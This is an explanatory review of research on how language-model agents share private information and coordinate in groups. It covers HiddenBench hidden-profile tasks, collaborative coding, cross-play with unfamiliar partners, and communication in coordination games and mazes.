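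All four know seven facts. A bridge leads to West City, which has hotels with supplies. A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, which has a usable school that lacks privacy, but a mudslide has blocked the trails. Based on these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't.

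| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts together mean that the bridge will flood, which rules out West City. The other two together mean that there is a fire on the way to East Town. North Hill is the right answer because cars can still use its driveway. None of the private facts seems important alone. For example, agent 4 knows about a fire but not where the truck is. Any three of the facts rule out only one of the two wrong options, and the other still looks like a good choice, so one silent agent can lead the group to the wrong decision.

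If each of N agents independently reveals its fact with probability d, the group hears all N facts with probability dᴺ. After CoSIR training, agents revealed their facts 74.3% of the time. At that rate, a group of four would hear all its facts only 30% of the time, and a group of seven 12%.

### Results on 65 tasks

HiddenBench has 65 tasks, seven for groups of three and 58 for groups of four. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest, keeping 57 of its 200 proposals. A task qualified only if GPT-4.1 agents working alone got it right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own.

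They then ran ten sessions per task with each of 15 models from OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. These included GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, several versions of GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. The agents took turns writing one or two sentences and then voted separately. They were not told that they had different facts. A group's score is the share of its members that voted for the right option.

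Groups with split information scored 30.1% after discussion, averaged over the models, while single agents with all the information scored 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups scored highest, at 67.1%, but a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent with all the information scored 98.1%. Discussion did not change GPT-5 Nano's score. Strong individual reasoning did not reliably predict how well a group would do, and the GPT-5 versions did not substantially outperform GPT-4.1-mini in groups.

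Li and colleagues also gave the three tasks they had written to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

| | Own facts, before discussion | Own facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. People were therefore better at pooling what they knew, although they did worse than GPT-4.1 when given all the facts.

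Li and colleagues generated new tasks for groups of five or more. With GPT-4.1, discussion raised the score by about 35 percentage points in groups of three but by only 0.6 in groups of seven.

| Group size | Score before discussion | Score after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 16.7% | 51.4% |
| 4 agents | 7.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 agents | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| 6 agents | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| 7 agents | 1.7% | 2.3% |

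Larger groups should score somewhat lower because they have more private facts to collect. If the groups of three succeeded exactly when all three facts came out, each agent disclosed its fact about 80% of the time. At that rate, groups of seven should have scored about 21%, but they scored 2.3%. Agents in larger groups may therefore have disclosed their facts less often, or found them harder to combine. The exact pattern is uncertain, because there were only five tasks at each of the larger sizes and groups of six did better than groups of five.

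### Where the discussion breaks down

A group can fail because nobody states the crucial facts or because nobody uses them. To find out which was happening, Li and colleagues attached everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could evidently use the facts once they were shared.

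In a second test, an extra agent summarised the discussion after each round, adding no new information. GPT-4.1 reached only 24.1%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.3%, so some Gemini groups had apparently lost track of facts they had heard.

These gains start from an unusually low base. GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% across all 58 four-agent tasks, so the 18 tasks must have been harder than average or the runs set up differently. The gains would probably be smaller on the whole benchmark, but since scores rose above 90%, the main problem was almost certainly that agents weren't disclosing what they knew.

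Asking agents to disclose their facts was less effective than forcing them to. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 36.7% when the prompt explained that members had different information and 46.7% when it told them to share everything. Longer discussions did not solve the problem either. The score was 10.8% with five rounds, 23.3% with 15 and 13.3% with 20, though with only three tasks, the drop from 15 to 20 rounds could be due to chance.

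The transcripts suggest that good groups ask for information they lack. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent might say, "Your point about the dam is new to me", and ask what else the others knew. Weaker groups agreed on East Town before anyone mentioned the private facts. A permanent dissenter can badly hurt a group that already shares information well. Telling one agent to argue against the others cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 88.9% to 30.6%, though it roughly doubled GPT-4.1's, to 49.2%.

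Agents may also keep a disagreement to themselves. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a group in which most members start out wrong. Let c be the probability that an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway, and a the probability that it then adopts this answer privately. Let γ be the rate at which open disagreement corrects agents, minus the rate at which it misleads them. In each round, the correct minority changes by a factor of

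1 + (1 − c)γ − c·a

It grows only if c is below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, c* is 0.55, so the group can recover if agents hide less than 55% of their disagreements. If a rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues gave hidden-profile tasks to nine models and asked each agent privately for its answer. As the model predicts, discussion helped less the further c was above c*. Agents hid more disagreement when told to value cohesion and less when told to answer honestly. Models that reason before answering often voiced their disagreement, but their private answers also shifted readily to the majority's. They mainly disclosed clues that supported their own answer, and discussion helped more when the researchers turned off reasoning in these models.

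Requiring agents to state their private answers helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini. With the other three, the agents already agreed in private as well as in public, so there was little dissent to reveal. Honest voting is not enough in such groups because they still lack the clue that would change the vote. Each message could contain only a recommendation and at most one clue, so agents that can argue freely might behave differently.

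### Exchange, then decide

Li and colleagues also designed a short procedure that makes agents more likely to state their private facts without telling them that any facts are private. With four agents, it works as follows:

1. Give each agent the task, the options, the shared facts and its own private fact, with the facts in random order.
2. Hold two exchange rounds. In each round, every agent reads the earlier messages, states one or two facts that matter for the decision, and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong.
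3. Ask every agent to summarise the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and then to vote.
4. Record the share of correct votes. Li and colleagues ran each task five times.

On the same 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 4.3% to 74.3%.

The agents can't have been choosing facts at random. In the evacuation task, each agent knows eight facts and states at most four over the two rounds. If agents chose at random, each would state its private fact at most half the time, and all four private facts would come out at most 6% of the time. The agents probably did better partly because they can see what others have already said and avoid repeating it. Asking for a reason against the leading option should also help, because the private facts are the ones that count against it. Testing the two instructions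 separately would show which matters more.

### Newer models, and a controller that decides who speaks

Babu and colleagues ran HiddenBench on 15 open-weight models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V4 from 2026. They scored the group's final choice instead of averaging individual votes. The table compares three setups: discussions in which agents simply took turns, single agents that had every fact, and discussions run by a rule-based controller the researchers built.

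| Model | Taking turns | All facts, no discussion | Rule-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 63.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.6% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.1% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Average of 15 models | 28.5% | 73.1% | 84.3% |

The newer models therefore have the same problem when they only take turns. It is unclear whether the strongest closed models of late 2026 still have it, because HiddenBench results for them are hard to find.

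The controller, called Consilience, never sees the private facts. After each message, every agent reports how probable it considers each option. The controller uses these reports and the public discussion to estimate how uncertain and divided the group is, whether the last message added evidence or repeated old points, and how long the discussion has become. It also watches for premature agreement, which it measures as

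P = p·(1 − G), if p > 0.70, G < 0.30 and t < K + 2

and as zero otherwise. Here p is the group's average probability for the leading option, G is the amount of new evidence in the last message on a scale from 0 to 1, t is the round, and K is the number of options. Suppose there are three options, and by round 2 the group is 80% confident after a message with an evidence score of 0.1. Then P is 0.72, which is a warning that the group is confident without much reason.

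The rule-based version picks the next step as follows:

- If the group is confident but recent evidence is weak, it asks the agent that disagrees most to test the leading option.
- If agents disagree widely, it asks that same agent to explain its view.
- If messages are repetitive or uninformative, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a new fact.
- Otherwise, it asks the agent that has spoken least for evidence that supports or rules out an option.

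For most models, the controller scored higher than a single agent with all the facts, possibly because an agent that receives every fact at once may still overlook some. The comparison with taking turns is not entirely fair, because Consilience's prompts label some facts as "visible only to you" and tell agents to share relevant evidence, whereas HiddenBench deliberately leaves agents unaware that their information differs. Telling GPT-4.1 agents about this difference had already helped them, so the prompts may account for part of the controller's gain over taking turns.

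Babu and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee. Before committing to a step, the system tries every available one, compares the resulting discussions on a combined score, and replaces the controller's choice if it falls too far short of the best. The guarantee covers only this score for a single round, and doesn't mean the group will reach the right answer. With four possible steps and four agents, each round needs four trial messages and 16 new probability reports, or 20 model calls for one message the group keeps. For the 12 models tested both ways, the rule-based controller averaged 83% with this check and 82% without it, so the extra calls seem to have improved accuracy very little.

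### Coding, survival and building tasks

Agents that write software together can't state everything they know in one message, as agents in HiddenBench can, because their plans and files keep changing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program, and could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. Both models date from 2025, so these rates are probably out of date.

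Messages reduced merge conflicts, in which the agents' edits to the same code clash, for four of the five models, but did not significantly raise any model's success rate. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without discussing what the code should do. In one failed task, the agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed the parameter values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42%, an agent had clearly announced its work, but its partner proceeded as if that work would not exist. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in 26%, the communication itself broke down, such as when a question went unanswered. In the largest group, unlike in the HiddenBench failures, the partner had received the information. A fact about a file the partner can't see may be harder to use than a clue in a short discussion, because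 the partner has to keep applying it through dozens of later edits.

Messages made more difference in ALEM, a survival game in which agents explore, trade, craft tools and fight. Some of its tasks require two or more agents to act in the same step or to finish each other's work within a short time. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) removed the message channel in the hardest setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the tasks that required coordination fell from 17.5% to 5.3% of the maximum, while its score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Gemma 4 31B's coordination score fell from 8.8% to 3.8%.

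Gemini's messages proposed a joint target or gave a teammate something to do more often than Gemma's did. The biggest difference was in timing, which 35.7% of Gemini's messages addressed, compared with 21.7% of Gemma's. A teammate can act on "hit the rock now" immediately, which may be why messages helped more here than in CooperBench.

More sharing can also hinder coordination. In CRAFT, by Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026), three directors each see one wall of a target structure made of coloured blocks. A builder that can't see the target follows their instructions, adding or removing one block per turn for 20 turns. The study tested fifteen models as directors. The builder was always GPT-4o-mini, which chose from up to five moves that a program had already checked against the target. This makes the builder's job unrealistically easy but helps separate bad instructions from bad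 building.

Gemini 3 Flash made the most progress, with a combined score of 67.5%. The much smaller Mistral 7B reached 63.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 28.5%. On average, the seven proprietary models scored 38.7% and the eight open ones 52.5%, even though an automated grader rated the proprietary models' individual messages higher. The grader rated individual messages about equally whether or not the builder chose a checked move that turn. The turns differed in whether the directors' messages together gave the builder enough information.

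Much of the problem was that directors asked for too many corrections. Directors that made more use of what only they could see tended to request more removals, sometimes before the builder had made any mistakes. Each of the three directors might want a different block removed, and an unnecessary removal wastes two turns, one to take the block away and one to replace it. Once Nath and colleagues controlled for excess removals, directors' use of their private information was no longer significantly correlated with progress. This analysis covers only 15 models and is correlational, but it suggests that directors also need to agree on which private observation the builder should act on first.

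### What discussion adds when nothing is hidden

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, measured separately how much splitting information between agents hurts performance and how much talking helps. They gave seven models 180 problems in which agents design a menu or divide up tasks and resources, with at most six rounds of discussion. They tested four of the models in three ways on the task-allocation problems. The scores, from runs without mathematical tools, are percentages of the best possible reward.

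| Model | Split facts, discussion | All facts, one agent | All facts, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

Wang and colleagues found that discussion helped all four models even when every agent had all the facts, because it let agents reconsider and correct mistakes. For GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini, this benefit outweighed the disadvantage of starting with split information. Some of a group's score with split facts therefore comes from catching errors, so the score understates how much information the group failed to share.

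The wording of facts also matters. When the menu problems gave guests' preferences as numbers, pairs of GPT-5.1 agents scored 95.6, almost as much as a single agent with all the information. When the problems gave partial descriptions in ordinary language, the pairs scored 56.0, compared with 90.7 for the single agent. The pairs' low score came mainly from menus that broke a constraint, such as by using unavailable ingredients. Invalid menus score zero, and only 60% of the pairs' menus were valid, though the valid ones averaged about 93.

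### When to ask, what to volunteer and when to stop

A question is most useful when an agent knows what it is missing. In the evacuation task, agent 4 could ask where the supply truck was, but agent 1 had no reason to ask about a dam. Agents that don't know what others know can still ask whoever has said least. When Babu and colleagues removed the step of asking the quietest agent from Consilience, accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points. It fell by 3.8 points when they removed the request for a new fact, and did not change on average when they removed the request to explain a disagreement.

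Volunteering a fact takes one message, while asking for it and getting an answer takes two. In CooperBench, agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, and about a third of those messages were questions. Pairs that avoided conflicts sent 2.04 plans for every question, compared with 1.31 for pairs that had conflicts. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent opened with a plan and 51.5% of other runs. Khatua and colleagues suggest that questions are often a sign that a pair is already having problems, so these figures don't show that asking fewer questions would help.

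The most valuable facts for an agent to volunteer are those that the others lack and that could change the decision, but the agent often can't tell which facts these are. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) tested rules for what a group of agents should keep in its memory and concludes that neither rarity nor relevance is a safe rule, because rare facts may support the wrong answer and misleading facts can be on topic. The deciding model also gave extra weight to facts attributed to many agents, so a fact that only one agent knew is at a disadvantage even after it is shared. That agent may therefore need to explain what the fact rules out. In coding, precise details help. Pairs of agents that avoided conflicts mentioned line numbers 32.6 times per run, compared with 22.5 for the others.

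A good time for a group to stop is when everyone has contributed and new messages no longer add evidence. Agreement alone is a less reliable sign, because shared facts can lead a group to agree on the wrong option immediately. Babu and colleagues compared stopping times over 400 trials with Qwen3-8B, choosing at random among the steps that passed their check. Two controllers that let discussions run for nearly ten messages both succeeded in 82.75% of trials. The rule-based controller stopped after an average of 3.24 messages and succeeded in 64.5%. Each group had four agents, so under this controller they often voted before hearing from everyone.

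The number of messages is only part of what each procedure requires. The table assumes that there are four agents and that, in the first three procedures, each speaks once per round.

| Procedure | Messages before the vote | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion, 15 rounds | 60 | Agents reread a growing record |
| Everyone states all their facts | 4, plus any discussion | 32 statements of only 11 different facts in the evacuation task |
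| Exchange, then decide | 8 | 4 final summaries |
| Consilience, longer discussions | About 10 | 4 probability reports per message, or about 20 model calls with the full check |

When agents have only a few facts each, stating all of them is the simplest option and had the best results in HiddenBench. When each agent has thousands of lines of code or logs, this becomes impractical and the agents have to select what to send. A low-effort way to start is a short exchange in which they ask each other for evidence against the answer they currently favour.

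## Testing agents with partners built by others

Most groups in the information-sharing experiments consisted of copies of one model. Copies may phrase things alike and make the same guesses when something is unclear, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would do with an unfamiliar partner, which researchers test with cross-play.

### The cross-play test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Build several agents separately.
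2. Let each agent play with a copy of itself.
3. Pair each agent with every other one, in both roles, for enough games to average out luck.
4. Compare the self-play scores with the cross-play scores.

Suppose three agents have each learned to use the light in Cat and Dog. Agents A and C turn it on for a cat, and agent B turns it on for a dog. The rows of the table show who plays Alice and the columns show who plays Bob.

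| | A as Bob | B as Bob | C as Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as Alice | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| B as Alice | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| C as Alice | 10 | −10 | 10 |

Self-play, on the diagonal, scores a perfect 10 every time, while the other six cells average −3.3. The average doesn't show that A and C work perfectly together, so it helps to look at the individual cells too. Three agents are also too few, because if each picks its rule at random, all three will agree a quarter of the time. Cross-play would then look perfect, even though a fourth agent would have only an even chance of understanding them.

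Thomas, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-lingual agents through multi-headed neural networks*, produced tables of this kind for invented codes. They trained four speaker-listener pairs separately on the digit-sum game of Eccles and colleagues, then tested every speaker with every listener. Each pair had invented a different code. When the agents switched partners, they learned a new code but forgot much of the old one, and their reward dropped when they went back to their old partners. Giving each network a separate output layer for each partner prevented the forgetting, but this works only if an agent knows who its partner is. The agents also had 75,000 games to learn each new code.

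### Two answers from reinforcement learning

Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains agents to avoid choices that depend on arbitrary labels. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Training then maximises

E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where J is the expected total reward, π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and φ is a symmetry drawn at random. In practice, the training program gives each player its own random relabelling in every game, so the players can't settle on a particular label.

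In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine levers that give a reward of 1, so an agent can't rely on choosing the same one as its partner. The lever that gives 0.9 stays fixed. Hu and colleagues found in their experiment that separately trained other-play agents all settled on this lever. They also proved that if labels carry no shared meaning, an agent whose partner uses other-play can do no better than to use it too.

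The method can remove only the conventions that depend on a listed symmetry. In Hanabi, for example, a designer can swap the colours freely but can't swap colour hints with number hints, because players must play cards in numerical order. Two agents could therefore still disagree about whether a colour hint means "play this" or "keep this".

Off-belief learning, the method Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no list of symmetries. An agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, but plans on the assumption that everyone will act sensibly from now on. The value of an action a after a history τ is

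Q(a | τ) = E[ R(s, a) + V(next) ], with s drawn from B₀(s | τ)

B₀ is the probability of each state if everyone had followed π₀ so far, R is the immediate reward, and V is the value of continuing with the policy being learned.

In Cat and Dog, a random Alice turns on the light equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from it. Guessing is worth 0 on average, so he stops for a payoff of 0.5. Alice can work this out. She also knows that Bob will name the animal correctly if he sees it, so she removes the wall for a net payoff of 5. Both parts of the assumption matter. If Alice expected Bob's next move to be random as well, removing the wall would be worth about −4.8, and she would stop for a payoff of 1.

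Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agents' choices, the method has only one solution, so separate training runs should produce compatible agents. These agents scored 20.92 out of 25 at Hanabi without any conventions, while SAD scored 23.97 using conventions that only its training partners knew. Designers can also repeat the process, using the first policy as the new π₀. A second-level agent assumes that its partner had sensible reasons for its past actions, so if the partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it.

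If applied strictly, both methods would lose the advantage of English. Swapping the words "cat" and "dog" in Alice's messages changes no reward, so other-play would treat the words as arbitrary labels. A random speaker says "cat" equally often for both animals, so off-belief learning would ignore the word. In principle, a designer could choose a π₀ that uses ordinary English. Agents would then take "cat" to mean a cat and infer nothing more from it.

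### Language models in nine small games

Hayler and colleagues tested whether language models coordinate with strangers without being trained to. A text agent reads a description of the game and its history so far, then chooses its next action. A code agent reads the description once and writes a program that can play both roles. In cross-play, one agent's program plays one role and another agent's program plays the other. The researchers told the agents how cross-play works and instructed them to aim for a high score in it.

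The table shows how often two copies of the same text agent failed badly, which in Cat and Dog means a total reward of zero or less. The second figure in each pair is from games where both agents also received a short set of coordination principles.

| Game | What the players must do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal the animal or remove the wall | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
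| Ad-hoc conventions | Play a version with new labels for ten rounds | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
| Permuted signals | The same, but Alice can't see which signal her button sends | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card, where one rule pays best | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a card, where two rules pay equally | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
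| Narrow Tunnel | Pass each other where only one fits | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
| Matrix Game | Meet at a rewarded cell of a grid | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
| Permuted Levers | Pick the same lever, numbered differently for each player | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

These are simple games and the partners were identical, so failure rates of 10% or 20% are high. Pairs of different models also did badly in Cat and Dog.

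The agents' written reasoning shows how this happened. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It identified removing the wall as safe, but decided that turning on the light would usually stand for the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that "the natural convention is 'light on = dog'" and didn't consider stopping.

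When Hayler and colleagues asked each model 100 times for its move in the same situation, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so a partner could not tell from the light which animal it was. The much smaller Qwen3-14B usually followed the best policy for playing with a stranger, removing the wall as Alice and stopping as Bob when it saw only a light.

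Code agents played almost perfectly with themselves and failed with others. The table gives their average scores in Cat and Dog.

| Model that wrote the program | With itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
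| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Each model's figure in the middle column comes from only three pairs of programs, so it is rough. Still, the results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro show that pairing several runs of one system can be misleading. Both would have passed that test, but they did worse than the other three when paired with programs from different models.

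### When labels help and when they mislead

Many code agents tried to coordinate by alphabetical order or by the order of the options. Some put cat before dog and on before off, which makes "on" mean cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which makes "off" mean cat. Such rules also depend on the language, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Changes in wording affected how the agents played, even though the rewards, and therefore the best move, stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B more often ended the game as Alice. Translating the game into German strengthened Qwen's shift. Telling agents that their partner was an identical copy made the results even worse. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise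 always turned the light on. It apparently expected its copy to find the same rule natural, although its own choice of rule was inconsistent.

Labels can also help programs coordinate, as the two versions of Tiny Hanabi show. The first player must use an action, A or C, to signal card 1 or card 2. In the Fixed version, both ways of matching actions to cards score 10, and the safe option scores 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53, because most matched A with 1 and C with 2. In the original version, only the reverse matching always scores 10. Some programs chose that matching for its higher score, while others kept to alphabetical order, and the average dropped to 6.48.

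Text agents did best in Hint-Guess, a game that depends on everyday reasoning about what a partner means. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows a card from its own hand as a hint. Suppose the guesser holds A1 and B2, the target is B2, and the hinter holds A1 and C3. The hinter should show C3. It would have shown A1 if the target were A1, so the guesser can rule out A1. In every game of this type, and in 94% of games of the hardest type, text agents from four companies gave the hint a person would give. They scored at least as well as people in an earlier study, who averaged 0.75 out of 1. Code agents did poorly because they went back to sorting cards alphabetically or by position.

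### More reasoning has mixed effects

When GPT-5 mini did more reasoning before answering, its score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 to 0.86 because it more often wrongly concluded that a shared convention existed. Among newer models, more reasoning took Claude Opus 5 from removing the wall in 0% of games to 74%, and Grok 4.5 from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 11% at its highest reasoning setting, well below the older GPT-5.2.

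These models can all calculate that removing the wall yields 5. The hard part is deciding how likely a stranger is to share their rule. Longer reasoning can as easily produce a better excuse for a rule as a reason to doubt it.

### Shared principles

Designers who can't agree on a plan for a game might still agree on general advice. Hayler and colleagues call such advice a coordination-friendly definition and add it to every agent's prompt. In their hand-written version, they tell agents to avoid an action if it relies on a signalling rule that an equivalent rule could replace, or on a division of roles that would work equally well reversed.

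In a later test using Cat and Dog, they paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination. With the principles, all 16 combinations scored exactly 5. Without them, pairs of different models averaged 2.9. Showing the agents examples of good play from other games was less reliable than stating the principles. Each combination played only five games, but luck is unlikely to explain why all 16 got the same score with the principles.

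The researchers also had a program search for better principles. GPT-5.4 proposed changes over 20 rounds, and the search kept the versions that helped programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast work together in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The winning version advises agents to prefer actions that make sense under several ways a partner might plausibly interpret them. It is about a third as long as the hand-written one and helped Grok's text agent more. Neither version raised text agents' scores in a small form of Hanabi.

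The main drawback of the principles is excessive caution. In the ten-round games, Bob can stop in the first round, find out afterwards what Alice's signal meant, and follow it from then on, for a total of 0.5 + 9 × 10 = 90.5. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 95.8 in the ad-hoc conventions game without the principles, but with them it removed the wall every time and scored 50. Programs by different models also lost the benefit of the alphabet in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where their average fell from 9.53 to 7.10.

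The trade-off favors caution in Brittle Bridge because a misunderstanding can cause a collapse, which loses 1,000 points. With the principles, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because both players kept waiting for each other to cross, but its average score improved from −150 to −16. Even one collapse in the 50 games would have brought the average below −16, so the failures with the principles must all have been delays.

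The players in these games could not talk to each other and signalled almost entirely through their actions. The study therefore shows how language models behave when they have not used words to settle on a convention, but not how they would do if they could talk.

### What messages add

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested one-word messages in a four-player Stag Hunt. Players do best by hunting the stag together, but each has a safer choice if they can't count on the others. The players were four different models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Their cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 96.7% when each could send one word before choosing. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, messages raised the rate from 52.2% to 100%.

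The messages were cheap talk, but a player had little to gain from lying, because a player who expects the others to hunt the stag does best by joining them. The messages were in English, so their meaning was already settled, and they only had to make the players confident enough to risk hunting the stag.

Messages were less useful when the players' interests conflicted. In a game where four players could contribute to a shared fund and pay to punish each other, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou report that other players exploited and punished those who announced they would cooperate. When the researchers made contributions much more valuable, messages raised both contributions and payoffs.

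Messages also gave little help in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick on the game Battle of the Sexes. In this game, two players each choose one of two options. If both choose the first, one earns 10 and the other 7. If both choose the second, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Each player sent the other one message before every move.

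Over ten rounds, GPT-4o agents learned to match moderately well without messages, but improved only slightly with them. Llama 4 agents improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. The results varied by language. In Vietnamese, Llama 4 did at least as well with messages as without them. The confidence intervals were wide, so the experiment doesn't establish that messages made matching worse.

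The result probably differs from the Stag Hunt because the players in Battle of the Sexes had two good outcomes and each preferred a different one. If both use their only message to propose their favourite, each knows what the other wants but not which option to choose. They would need a longer exchange or a rule for breaking ties, such as taking turns. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and instructions. Both players in Battle of the Sexes also ran on the same model, so the study did not test coordination between strangers.

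In both games, everyone knew the rules and payoffs, and the players sent messages about what they intended to do. Neither game tests whether strangers can share facts that only one of them knows.

### Unlike models in one maze

Davidson and colleagues tested this with their maze task, in which each agent has half the map. They ran 32 models, with at least 50 mazes for each mixed pair and 100 for each model with a copy of itself. Another model, GPT-4.1, extracted the agreed route from the conversation. The score is

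(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance left from the last valid position. Reaching the goal gives 1, and getting nowhere gives 0.

To measure the effect of collaboration, they also gave one agent both half-maps. Almost every model did reliably worse with a copy of itself than alone. GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes alone, but two copies scored 0.39 and completed only 1% of their mazes. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 0.99. The drop was largest for smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, and GPT-5-nano scored only 0.38 with a copy.

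The next table shows pairs from four companies. Each row gives the model that spoke first.

| Speaks first | Grok-3-mini second | Gemini 2.5 Flash second | Claude Sonnet 4 second | GPT-4.1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

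This differs greatly from the tables for Cat and Dog. Pairs of different models averaged 0.74 and pairs of copies 0.67, so on average these agents did no worse with strangers. Claude Sonnet 4's low score with itself explains most of the difference. Its copies sometimes split up to explore separately, which the grading couldn't handle. Without Claude, the averages are 0.75 and 0.74. Unfamiliarity did hurt some weaker pairs. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with a copy of itself than with the other.

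All 32 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher. The instructions also told agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which may have discouraged them from comparing maps before moving and so lowered their scores.

### What separates success from failure

In Cat and Dog, the players wanted the same thing but had not agreed on what the signal meant. The players in Battle of the Sexes already shared a language, but they still had to agree on which outcome to choose. In the Stag Hunt, players could coordinate with one word, without inventing a code or compromising. The maze falls between these cases because English covers most of what the agents need to say, but they must still work out how to name the cells and combine what they know.

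Successful pairs usually did this early. Davidson and colleagues used language models to annotate conversations from 53 pairings and scored each from 0 to 1 on whether the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps, and tried to merge them. Across pairings, this score correlated with success at 0.69. Agents that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, compared with 0.47 for those that chose moves as they went. Planning ahead did not help agents that had not first compared what they knew. The analysis controls for the models' strength, but it is observational, so some other ability could explain part of the link.

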